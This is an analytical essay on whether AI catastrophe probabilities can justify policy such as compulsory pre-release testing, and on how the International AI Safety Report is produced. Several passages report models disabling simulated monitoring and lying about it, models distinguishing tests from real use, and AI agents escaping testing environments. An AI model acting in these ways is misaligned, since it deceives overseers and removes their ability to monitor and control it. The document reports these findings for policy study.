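Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can't ignore a ban as they can a published forecast, so a government has to justify it. If a government banned the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, it would have to explain its risk estimate to everyone who benefits from them. Only the forecaster could supply that explanation, whether by induction, deduction or personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

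Induction means estimating from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts as similar, which is accurate enough to sell insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Forecasters considering whether Greece would leave the euro could compare it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these is much evidence of whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from the other examples only in degree, since no set of past cases is ever clearly the right one, but they think the choice is so uncertain for AI that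 the numbers don't mean much.

Deduction requires a theory reliable enough to calculate from. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks because they are a purely physical problem. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers predict when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this doesn't help them predict whether people could control it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree is structured as a deduction, but someone still has to guess the probability of each event in it.

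Even plentiful data may not make estimates of extinction risk reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve, and extended the curve until it reached the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. titotal advises against taking that estimate seriously, because the known attacks cover only a small part of the curve, and if the rest bent down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

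This leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the tournament gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might engage in. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

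### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on other subjects carries over to AI risk. Few people would believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even one who had called many elections correctly. They also use a thought experiment to argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks.

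Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, each know the true probability of every event on a long list. Their lists differ, but the probabilities on both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent, so G reports a one-in-a-million event as 10,000 times more likely than it is.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If you give an event 80 per cent and it happens, you score ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If you gave it 1 per cent, you score −4.6. Scores nearer zero are better. With G's minimum written as ε = 0.01, the calculation runs as follows:

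1. Only about one event in a hundred (a share of ε) has a true probability below 1 per cent, so G is wrong only about those.
2. On those events G's expected score is worse by an amount of the order of ε. Averaged over the whole list, the gap is therefore of the order of ε² = 0.0001.
3. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
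4. That figure must be much smaller than the gap before anyone can be confident that F is better. N must therefore be of the order of 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts.

Under the Brier score, the gap is only on the order of ε³, and the number of forecasts needed to detect it rises to about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell if a forecaster systematically overestimated rare risks.

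The numbers are so large partly because of the test's design. F and G predict different events, and 99 in 100 of those events provide no evidence of G's fault. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about a thousand would be enough. A tournament of that size would be big but feasible, and it could identify people who exaggerate ordinary rare risks, such as freak weather or the failure of a large bank. It would not show whether they also exaggerate the risk from AI, so the more serious objection is that forecasting skill may not carry over.

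### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily believe the change will be for the worse. In the AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters overlap with effective altruists, who often worry about AI, though in the tournament this overlap was much greater among the experts than among the superforecasters. Forecasters who win prizes for predicting one another's answers may also copy the last tournament's published medians.

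Scoring rules may add to the problem. The logarithmic rule gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but penalises her very little for giving a rare event too high a probability. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, her best answer under the rule is the average, 3.4 per cent, although her median estimate is 0.1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. But the average is the correct figure for anyone weighing expected losses, so this "inflation" is not an error in the way that following one's friends is.

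People also overestimate risks out of modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 per cent, because 1 per cent would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Other habits make estimates too low. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid frightening information. People may also multiply the probabilities of connected steps as if the steps were independent. The forecaster Nate Silver probably did this in 2015, when he assumed Donald Trump had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of several stages and so gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate AI risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out.

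Officials may misread even a carefully estimated probability. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They worry that experts turn vague fears into numbers, and that policy makers then turn those numbers back into vague fears. If officials take the numbers literally, even a small probability can justify almost any policy. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a complete halt to AI development would seem a small sacrifice in comparison.

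Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject such a halt and choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also welcome forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, if those forecasts measure something important. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

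### What supporters of forecasting reply

One reply is that numbers make people accountable. Anyone can check whether events that a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, which is impossible if the forecaster only calls a risk "negligible". If AI's progress repeatedly surprises a commentator, policy makers can give less weight to his or her reassurances. They can also see whether a panel becomes more worried from one year to the next. This is a good argument for publishing forecasts of the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept anyway. It is weaker for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because in the tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of existential risk.

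A more difficult reply for the two critics is that refusing to give a number only hides it. Posner's method of running a cost-benefit calculation backwards shows how. Suppose that compulsory testing before release would cost $2 billion a year, that an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and that testing would prevent one catastrophe in ten. These figures are invented. Testing is then worth its cost if the annual probability of catastrophe is at least

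$2 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.2 per cent.

A government that decides against testing because the risk is unknowable makes the same choice as one that believes the risk is below 1 in 500 a year. The critics could answer that it need not hold that belief, just as a jury can acquit someone without believing he is innocent. But the decision will still be wrong if the risk is higher than 1 in 500, so it would help the government to know that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor also have an approximate threshold, a thousandth of Khan's 15 per cent, which is 0.015 per cent or about 1 in 7,000. They would presumably not call someone with a much higher figure an optimist.

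The remaining reply is that the uncertainty also applies to the effects of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, and they promise to defend this in a later essay. But if nobody has a reference class or a theory for the risk from AI, nobody has one for how a restriction would change it. Ignorance alone can't show that restriction is either harmful or necessary. And if a policy should do some good when the risk is negligible, it seems fair to ask how well it would work when the risk is high.

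### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides have different obligations. People who use high estimates to justify state restrictions on others must defend those estimates, including against the charge of bias. A low estimate would need the same scrutiny if someone used it to demand restrictions.

This is a reasonable rule for a choice that affects only the person who makes it. But a company that releases a dangerous model also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and they could equally ask the state to justify allowing the release. Governments often put the burden of proof on the maker. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it, and an aircraft manufacturer has to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers. Whether to treat AI like a medicine or like a book is a political decision, and the lack of good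 probabilities doesn't settle it.

The principle that policy shouldn't rest on beliefs reasonable people can reject may also be too strict. Chemical regulators often rely on a model of low-dose effects that the data can't confirm, and a reasonable manufacturer could reject it. If that were enough to block a rule, regulators would have to abandon much of chemical regulation.

A more moderate version of the rule, that more burdensome restrictions need better evidence, survives these objections. Narayanan and Kapoor say that explanation matters most when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens. Under this version, a 3 per cent median from a tournament would be poor grounds for halting AI development. A testing requirement would need much less support, which could come from evidence unrelated to extinction, such as a model's ability to find security flaws. The rule does not support the claim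 that restrictions increase the risk, and critics would have to supply evidence for that.

### What had changed by November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor did not mean that AI was unimportant when they called it a "normal" technology, since they applied the term even to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compared their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, and explained why a middle ground between the two was hard to find.

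A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper places STABL on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, score high on AI's power and low on the obstacles. Defenders of existing institutions do the reverse. STABL aims to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, it accepts that clinical trials will limit how fast AI can produce cures, and asks how to make the trials faster.

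The most noticeable change is the attention Kapoor and colleagues give to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. They say they take it seriously and want early warning of it. They note that most existing tests use tasks with easily verified answers, on which AI has progressed rapidly. They plan regular tests on long, messy research projects. In their first such tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

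They also write that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they still object to protecting the status quo for its own sake. Their four founding theses include no probability of catastrophe. They call for a broad set of defences in which *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, becomes central. This fits the 2024 essay's call for policies that make sense at many levels of risk. The critics have become more interested in what advanced AI might do, but they are no more willing to base policy on a P(doom).

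### Randomness and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agrees that a single probability is a poor guide here, but he wants to replace it with better numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Rolling a normal die involves randomness, which probability handles well: you know what is on every face but not which one will come up. If you don't know what is on the faces, you are ignorant, and he thinks most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this kind.

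His example is a die with three faces that you have seen and three that you have not. One of the visible faces has a star and two are blank. You could reasonably give three different numbers for a star:

- One face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6. This is its *Belief*.
- Two faces certainly have no star, so up to four could have one. The *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
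- Of the three faces you have seen, one has a star. If the hidden faces are similar, the *probability* is 1/3.

Lohn records an expert's view of AI catastrophe in the same way, as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything that the evidence doesn't exclude, 1 − N. He calculates probability from the evidence alone, as C ÷ (C + N). Two experts can then arrive at the same probability from very different positions:

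| [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert with the numbers [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and puts the risk at one in four. More research would not change her mind, so a policy maker who trusts her should move straight to reducing the risk. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has hardly any evidence either way and can't rule out catastrophe. A policy maker who hears from him would benefit more from testing models before release, which might replace some of the ignorance with evidence.

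The method can also show what two groups disagree about. In the follow-up to the tournament, the sceptics' and the concerned group's starting medians differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. In his example, the sceptics assign 0.4995 to the evidence against and 0.5 to what they don't know, while the concerned group assigns 0.0015 and 0.998. He doesn't think this is what happened, because the concerned group's arguments suggest that it did see more evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

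The equal probabilities in the table depend on a formula that leaves out the unknown part of each expert's assessment. If the analyst instead split that part evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe for the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would be about 50 per cent. The formula can also give absurd results, such as a probability of 100 per cent for an expert with a trace of evidence for catastrophe and none against it, [0.001, 0, 0.999].

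Combining experts causes more trouble, because the same two estimates can produce answers that differ tenfold. Lohn considers one expert who is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and another who is 20 per cent certain. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, because each adds to the case for catastrophe and neither offers evidence against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other, and specialists disagree about how to handle this. *Dempster's rule* discards the contradiction and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. All these methods also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. Lohn recommends a form of averaging when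 evidence is shared in this way.

He concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. The 2024 critique also applies to them, since nobody can check a Belief of 0.001 either. Anything people know little about will have a high Plausibility, so a high value can't show that AI deserves more attention than other poorly understood dangers.

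Lohn's practical advice can be followed without the mathematics. When experts give a policy maker a probability, the policy maker should also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the event and against it.

### Deciding without a probability

Policy makers can also choose a method that doesn't need a probability of catastrophe. Mandatory testing before release is a useful case for trying such methods because it is a current proposal. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for laws requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release. In support, Microsoft, which builds AI models itself, cites the loss-of-control incidents of the preceding six months and AI's discovery of critical security flaws. A sceptic can examine events like these, so they come closer than a forecast of extinction to the justification that the 2024 essay demands.

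An *if-then commitment* ties a capability threshold to a response that a developer or government has chosen in advance. For example, a company might commit that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until safeguards prevent this. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests for these thresholds to tripwires.

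This approach clearly favours compulsory testing, since without a test nobody knows whether the "if" condition has been met. Voluntary promises may not be enough. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers set very different thresholds, outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, and competition tempts companies to carry on even if it has. A legal requirement could set the thresholds and the consequences, but someone must still decide which abilities are too dangerous, and that depends partly on how likely people are to misuse them. A rule that applies only at release can also come too late to prevent loss of control, since the agents that escaped in 2026 got out of testing environments.

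An analyst can compare policies at several probabilities, instead of choosing one, and look for a policy that does well across many of them. The table continues the invented example and adds a complete halt to AI development, which costs $500 billion a year and prevents nine in ten catastrophes. Each entry is the policy's annual cost plus the remaining expected damage, in billions of dollars.

| Annual risk of catastrophe | No requirement | Compulsory testing | Halt |
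|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 500 |
| 1% | 100 | 92 | 510 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 902 | 600 |

One common rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. The maximum regret is $400 billion with no requirement (if the risk is 10 per cent and the government should have chosen a halt), $302 billion with testing, and $500 billion with a halt. Under this rule, the government would choose testing without having to decide which risk estimate is correct.

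However, the result depends heavily on the chosen range. If the highest risk in the table were 13 per cent instead of 10, the greatest regret from testing would rise to $542 billion and the halt would become the better choice under this method. People who disagree about P(doom) will probably also disagree about where the range should end, so the method reduces their dispute but does not end it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is stricter, because they want a policy to help even if the risk is negligible. In the top row, testing costs $2 billion and prevents almost nothing, so it would meet their standard only if its other benefits, such as finding ordinary faults and security holes before customers do, were worth more than $2 billion. Those benefits are much easier to study than the risk of extinction.

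Governments planning for emergencies usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza led the United Kingdom's list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from a wide range of scenarios and asking what a government would have to be able to do in each. For instance, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, someone would have to notice, an agency would have to be in charge, and that agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down.

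They consider four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. For each threat they look for scenarios that cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives up to eight scenarios. They choose the scenarios for variety, not likelihood, because a narrow selection distorts the plans. For example, the US government once used 15 scenarios for its emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Raters then judge whether each government capability would apply in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what side effects it would have.

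In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing an AI already in use rose to 32 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as illustrations because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The method also doesn't avoid probability entirely, because a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it helps, which counts every scenario equally, however unlikely.

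For the testing decision, such planning draws attention to what happens after a model fails a test. A compulsory test achieves little if no official has the power to stop the release or knows whom to warn. Planners would also find scenarios in which the test doesn't help at all, such as the theft of a model before release. Carpenter (2026) suggests in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Those prices could help planners decide how much a missing capability matters.

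**Resilience.** Three researchers wrote a short guide for policy makers in 2026 with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. For example, a hospital that can run without its computer network doesn't need to forecast what will bring the network down.

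Someone who takes this approach would support compulsory testing mainly because others can act on the results. If testers find that a model is good at breaking into a common type of software, the software's makers can repair it before the model comes out. To keep the law adaptable, a supporter of this approach would let officials change the tests as models change and would have the law reviewed after a few years. But testing would be only one defence among several, because a company in another country may release a similar model without testing it. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

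Hospitals, power companies and taxpayers would pay for much of the work of building resilience, while a testing requirement puts more of the cost on the companies that create the risk. No society can protect everything, so someone has to decide what to protect first, which again requires judging what is likely to go wrong. Resilience also helps only if a disaster leaves enough of society intact to recover. Prevention is the only defence against extinction or a permanent loss of control, and a government that takes those outcomes seriously still has to decide how much to spend on it.

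## The International AI Safety Report

A government that distrusts any single estimate of the probability of catastrophe can instead ask experts to set out the evidence on each danger. Thirty countries agreed to do this together in November 2023. The resulting International AI Safety Report summarises scientific research on what *general-purpose AI* (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work. It doesn't recommend policies.

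### Origins and editions

The British government had first tried something similar on its own in 2023, when its Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office considered quantitative forecasting a limited tool, partly because forecasts can miss the effects of regulation, public acceptance or several AI systems working together. Its experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The office therefore described five plausible scenarios for 2030, which varied in AI's capabilities, who owned and had access to it, safety measures, public attitudes and relations between countries. Officials could use the scenarios to look for policies that worked in all five.

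The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, though many of the experts thought one highly unlikely. It said that to pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control over critical systems and be able to prevent anyone from switching them off. The 2009 panel of AI researchers had not given policy makers a list of such conditions.

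That November, Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 countries agreed to support an independent international report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain will provide the secretariat until the countries agree on a permanent international home. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, shares the secretariat's work.

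Bengio's team produced an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), in six months, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out before a summit in Paris. Two short updates followed, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered new capabilities, and the November update (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared just before a summit in India. It was still the current edition in November 2026, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited it.

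| Edition | Date | Contributing experts | Who nominated the advisory panel | US nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Yes |
| First | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | Yes |
| Second | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No |

The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research.

### Who decides what goes in

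The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the International AI Safety Report. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. For the 2026 edition, a team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts, and outside specialists reviewed the early ones. The combined draft then went to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies, and civil society organisations. The writers considered all the comments and decided which to accept.

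The panel must meet at least twice for each report. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page for this, headed "Differing views".

No government or company had a veto over the 2025 edition, but some panel members are government officials, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft. The UK government's claim that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the report is therefore a little too strong.

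The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments something close to a veto through line-by-line approval. If a draft warned that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a country that objected could hold out for softer wording under the climate panel's procedure, whereas Bengio could hear the objection and keep the sentence in the AI report. This allows his team to write faster and more bluntly, but it commits governments to very little. Each edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

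The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce as a member in July 2025. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the content, or simply have been withdrawing from international bodies, as it had just done with the World Health Organization.

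The report came out on time, with American academics among its writers and American companies among its reviewers. If it had needed line-by-line approval, an American objection could have delayed or weakened it. But the US government, which has the most power over the leading AI developers, now has no formal connection to the report. Readers could easily miss this change because the 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which include the EU, the UN and the OECD.

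### The evidence dilemma and biological weapons

Bengio and his colleagues want the report to help policy makers with the evidence dilemma. They warn that waiting too long is dangerous, but that governments that act too early may commit to measures that don't work. The United Nations panel described the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

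AI's knowledge of biology is fairly easy to test, but its effect on the number of biological attacks is almost impossible to measure. The International AI Safety Report says that the best models matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. People usually gain this kind of practical knowledge by working in a laboratory, so lacking it had been one of the obstacles for amateurs.

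An attacker who knew the answers to such questions would still need equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complicated procedures before they could make a weapon. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by running an *uplift study*, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. This is the kind of comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues want. Early studies found little or no effect. A later one by Anthropic found that its model, with the safeguards removed, gave people substantial help on tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon.

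The early results were weaker evidence of safety than they may appear, because the studies were small. Suppose 20 per cent of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and 40 per cent can with a model as well. With 10 people in each group, researchers would expect two successes against four, a difference that often arises by chance. They would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A small study could therefore report no significant effect even if the model had doubled people's success rate. By the time anyone had run a larger study, companies would probably have released better models.

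Another obstacle is that a realistic experiment might break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Publishing the results could also help an attacker. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep much of the relevant information secret. Specialists also disagree about whether AI is more useful to beginners or experts, which affects how many potential attackers a government should worry about.

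AI developers had to decide before anyone had resolved these questions. In 2025 three of them added safeguards to new models:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5 as having "High capability" in this area. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice cause severe harm.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its tests did not show that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but Anthropic could not rule this out.
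- Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under its safety rules, and the company added protections.

These companies added safeguards because they could not show that a model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous. This put the burden of proof on the maker, as drug regulation does. The drawbacks were modest because the safeguards were mainly filters that block dangerous questions and answers, although such filters can also hinder legitimate research.

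Governments did less than companies to manage AI risk. The International AI Safety Report describes most risk management as voluntary at the start of 2026, when only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. Companies had therefore largely set both the danger thresholds and the safeguards themselves.

The dilemma is less severe when a decision is easy to reverse. A company can remove an unnecessary filter the following month, but it cannot recall an open model, and users can strip out many of the model's safeguards. The same problem affects specialised AI tools for designing proteins and other biological materials. The 2026 edition cites a study which found that only 3 per cent of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

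Some of the measures in the 2026 edition meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Better disease surveillance and cleaner indoor air would help against natural epidemics as well as attacks.

### Disagreement and confidence

Experts disagree far more about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for a severe loss of control, rather than averaging expert opinions or giving a probability: AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. All three conditions must hold, as in Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

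The evidence was strongest for early signs of the first condition. In laboratory tests, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. They also reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which the UK government's 2023 paper had said future models might learn to do. This makes reassuring test results less trustworthy.

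The 2026 edition addresses the likelihood of such scenarios mainly by reporting that "some experts" find them implausible and others take them seriously. This is honest, but officials can't tell from it whether experts are evenly divided or a handful disagree with the rest. The climate panel, by contrast, attaches a probability to the word "likely". The report could have included survey and forecasting tournament results, with warnings about how much they depend on the definition of catastrophe and the choice of experts.

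The report is more precise about cyberattacks because it separates a trend from its cause. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87 per cent in a year, and some criminals were certainly using AI. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the growth of ransomware and data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. An official who saw only the 87 per cent figure could easily have attributed the whole increase to AI.

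Estimates of AI's abilities also need careful reading, because they depend on the success rate used. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best AI agents could complete, with a 50% success rate, programming and reasoning tasks that take a person more than two hours. Four months later, the second edition put the figure at about half an hour, because it was for tasks that agents completed "reliably". A government deciding whether to let an agent run a power station should probably use the shorter figure, but one worried about hackers might prefer the longer figure, since a criminal can often try again after a failure.

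The second edition also uses forecasts of AI's capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. People will be able to check both within a few years, which avoids the main weakness of extinction forecasts. By using scenarios, the report returns to the method that the British science office chose in 2023.

### What governments have done with it

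Governments have mostly used the report as background reading for summits. DSIT, the British technology department, said the first edition would inform discussions in Paris, and Bengio's team similarly said the second would inform those in India. Ministers from Britain and the summit's host country wrote forewords to each edition. DSIT also sent the first edition to Chi Onwurah, chair of a parliamentary committee. The UK government says members of the advisory panel are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

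Laws, budgets and summit commitments that exist because of the report are much harder to find. Governments can welcome the report without changing anything, or use it to advertise what they already do. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote that the 2026 edition had highlighted China's AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

The clearest influence is on research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agreement among researchers from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, draws on research proposals in Bengio's report. But Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee with Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, all senior advisers to the report's 2026 edition, and they might have recommended similar research without the report.

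Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations panel, so officials may hear similar warnings from several bodies and overestimate how many groups of experts have reached the same conclusion independently.

### Objections and replies

Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who is as eminent in the field, has dismissed such fears as nonsense. A chair who shared LeCun's views and had the same powers would probably have chosen different writers and given less space to loss of control.

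Bengio did include prominent sceptics. Kapoor helped write the second edition and Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy. The report also concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, which one would not expect from a chair who was merely promoting his own fears. Still, the sceptics could only advise on decisions that were Bengio's to make.

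He also has a professional interest in some of the research. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safe AI without goals of its own, and the second edition lists this approach among many possible ways to prevent loss of control. The title page gives his affiliation with LawZero, but the report does not mention LawZero's connection to the approach. Similar overlaps are common in a field this small. Murray, who led the work on SaferAI's cyber risk models, led a chapter, and SaferAI was one of the outside reviewers.

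The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes many harmful uses of AI, such as a faulty facial recognition system that leads to a wrongful arrest. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered.

Bengio and colleagues reply that governments most need help where the evidence is thinnest, and that the United Nations panel deals with the wider effects. This is a sensible division of labour if governments read both reports, but it suits some countries better than others. India's technology minister called in his foreword for fair access to computing power and data. The first edition had a section on the divide between countries that can and cannot do advanced AI research, but the second does not.

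The report dates quickly. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test results for o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had advanced since his team assessed the risks. He admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach.

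Bengio and colleagues published two updates in 2025 because, as they wrote in the first, a yearly publication could not keep up with AI. No update seems to have followed the second edition, although the AI agents that escaped their testing environments in 2026 were a good reason for one. An escape is not a loss of control under the report's definition if people can stop the agent, but officials would want to know whether the February conclusion about current systems still holds.

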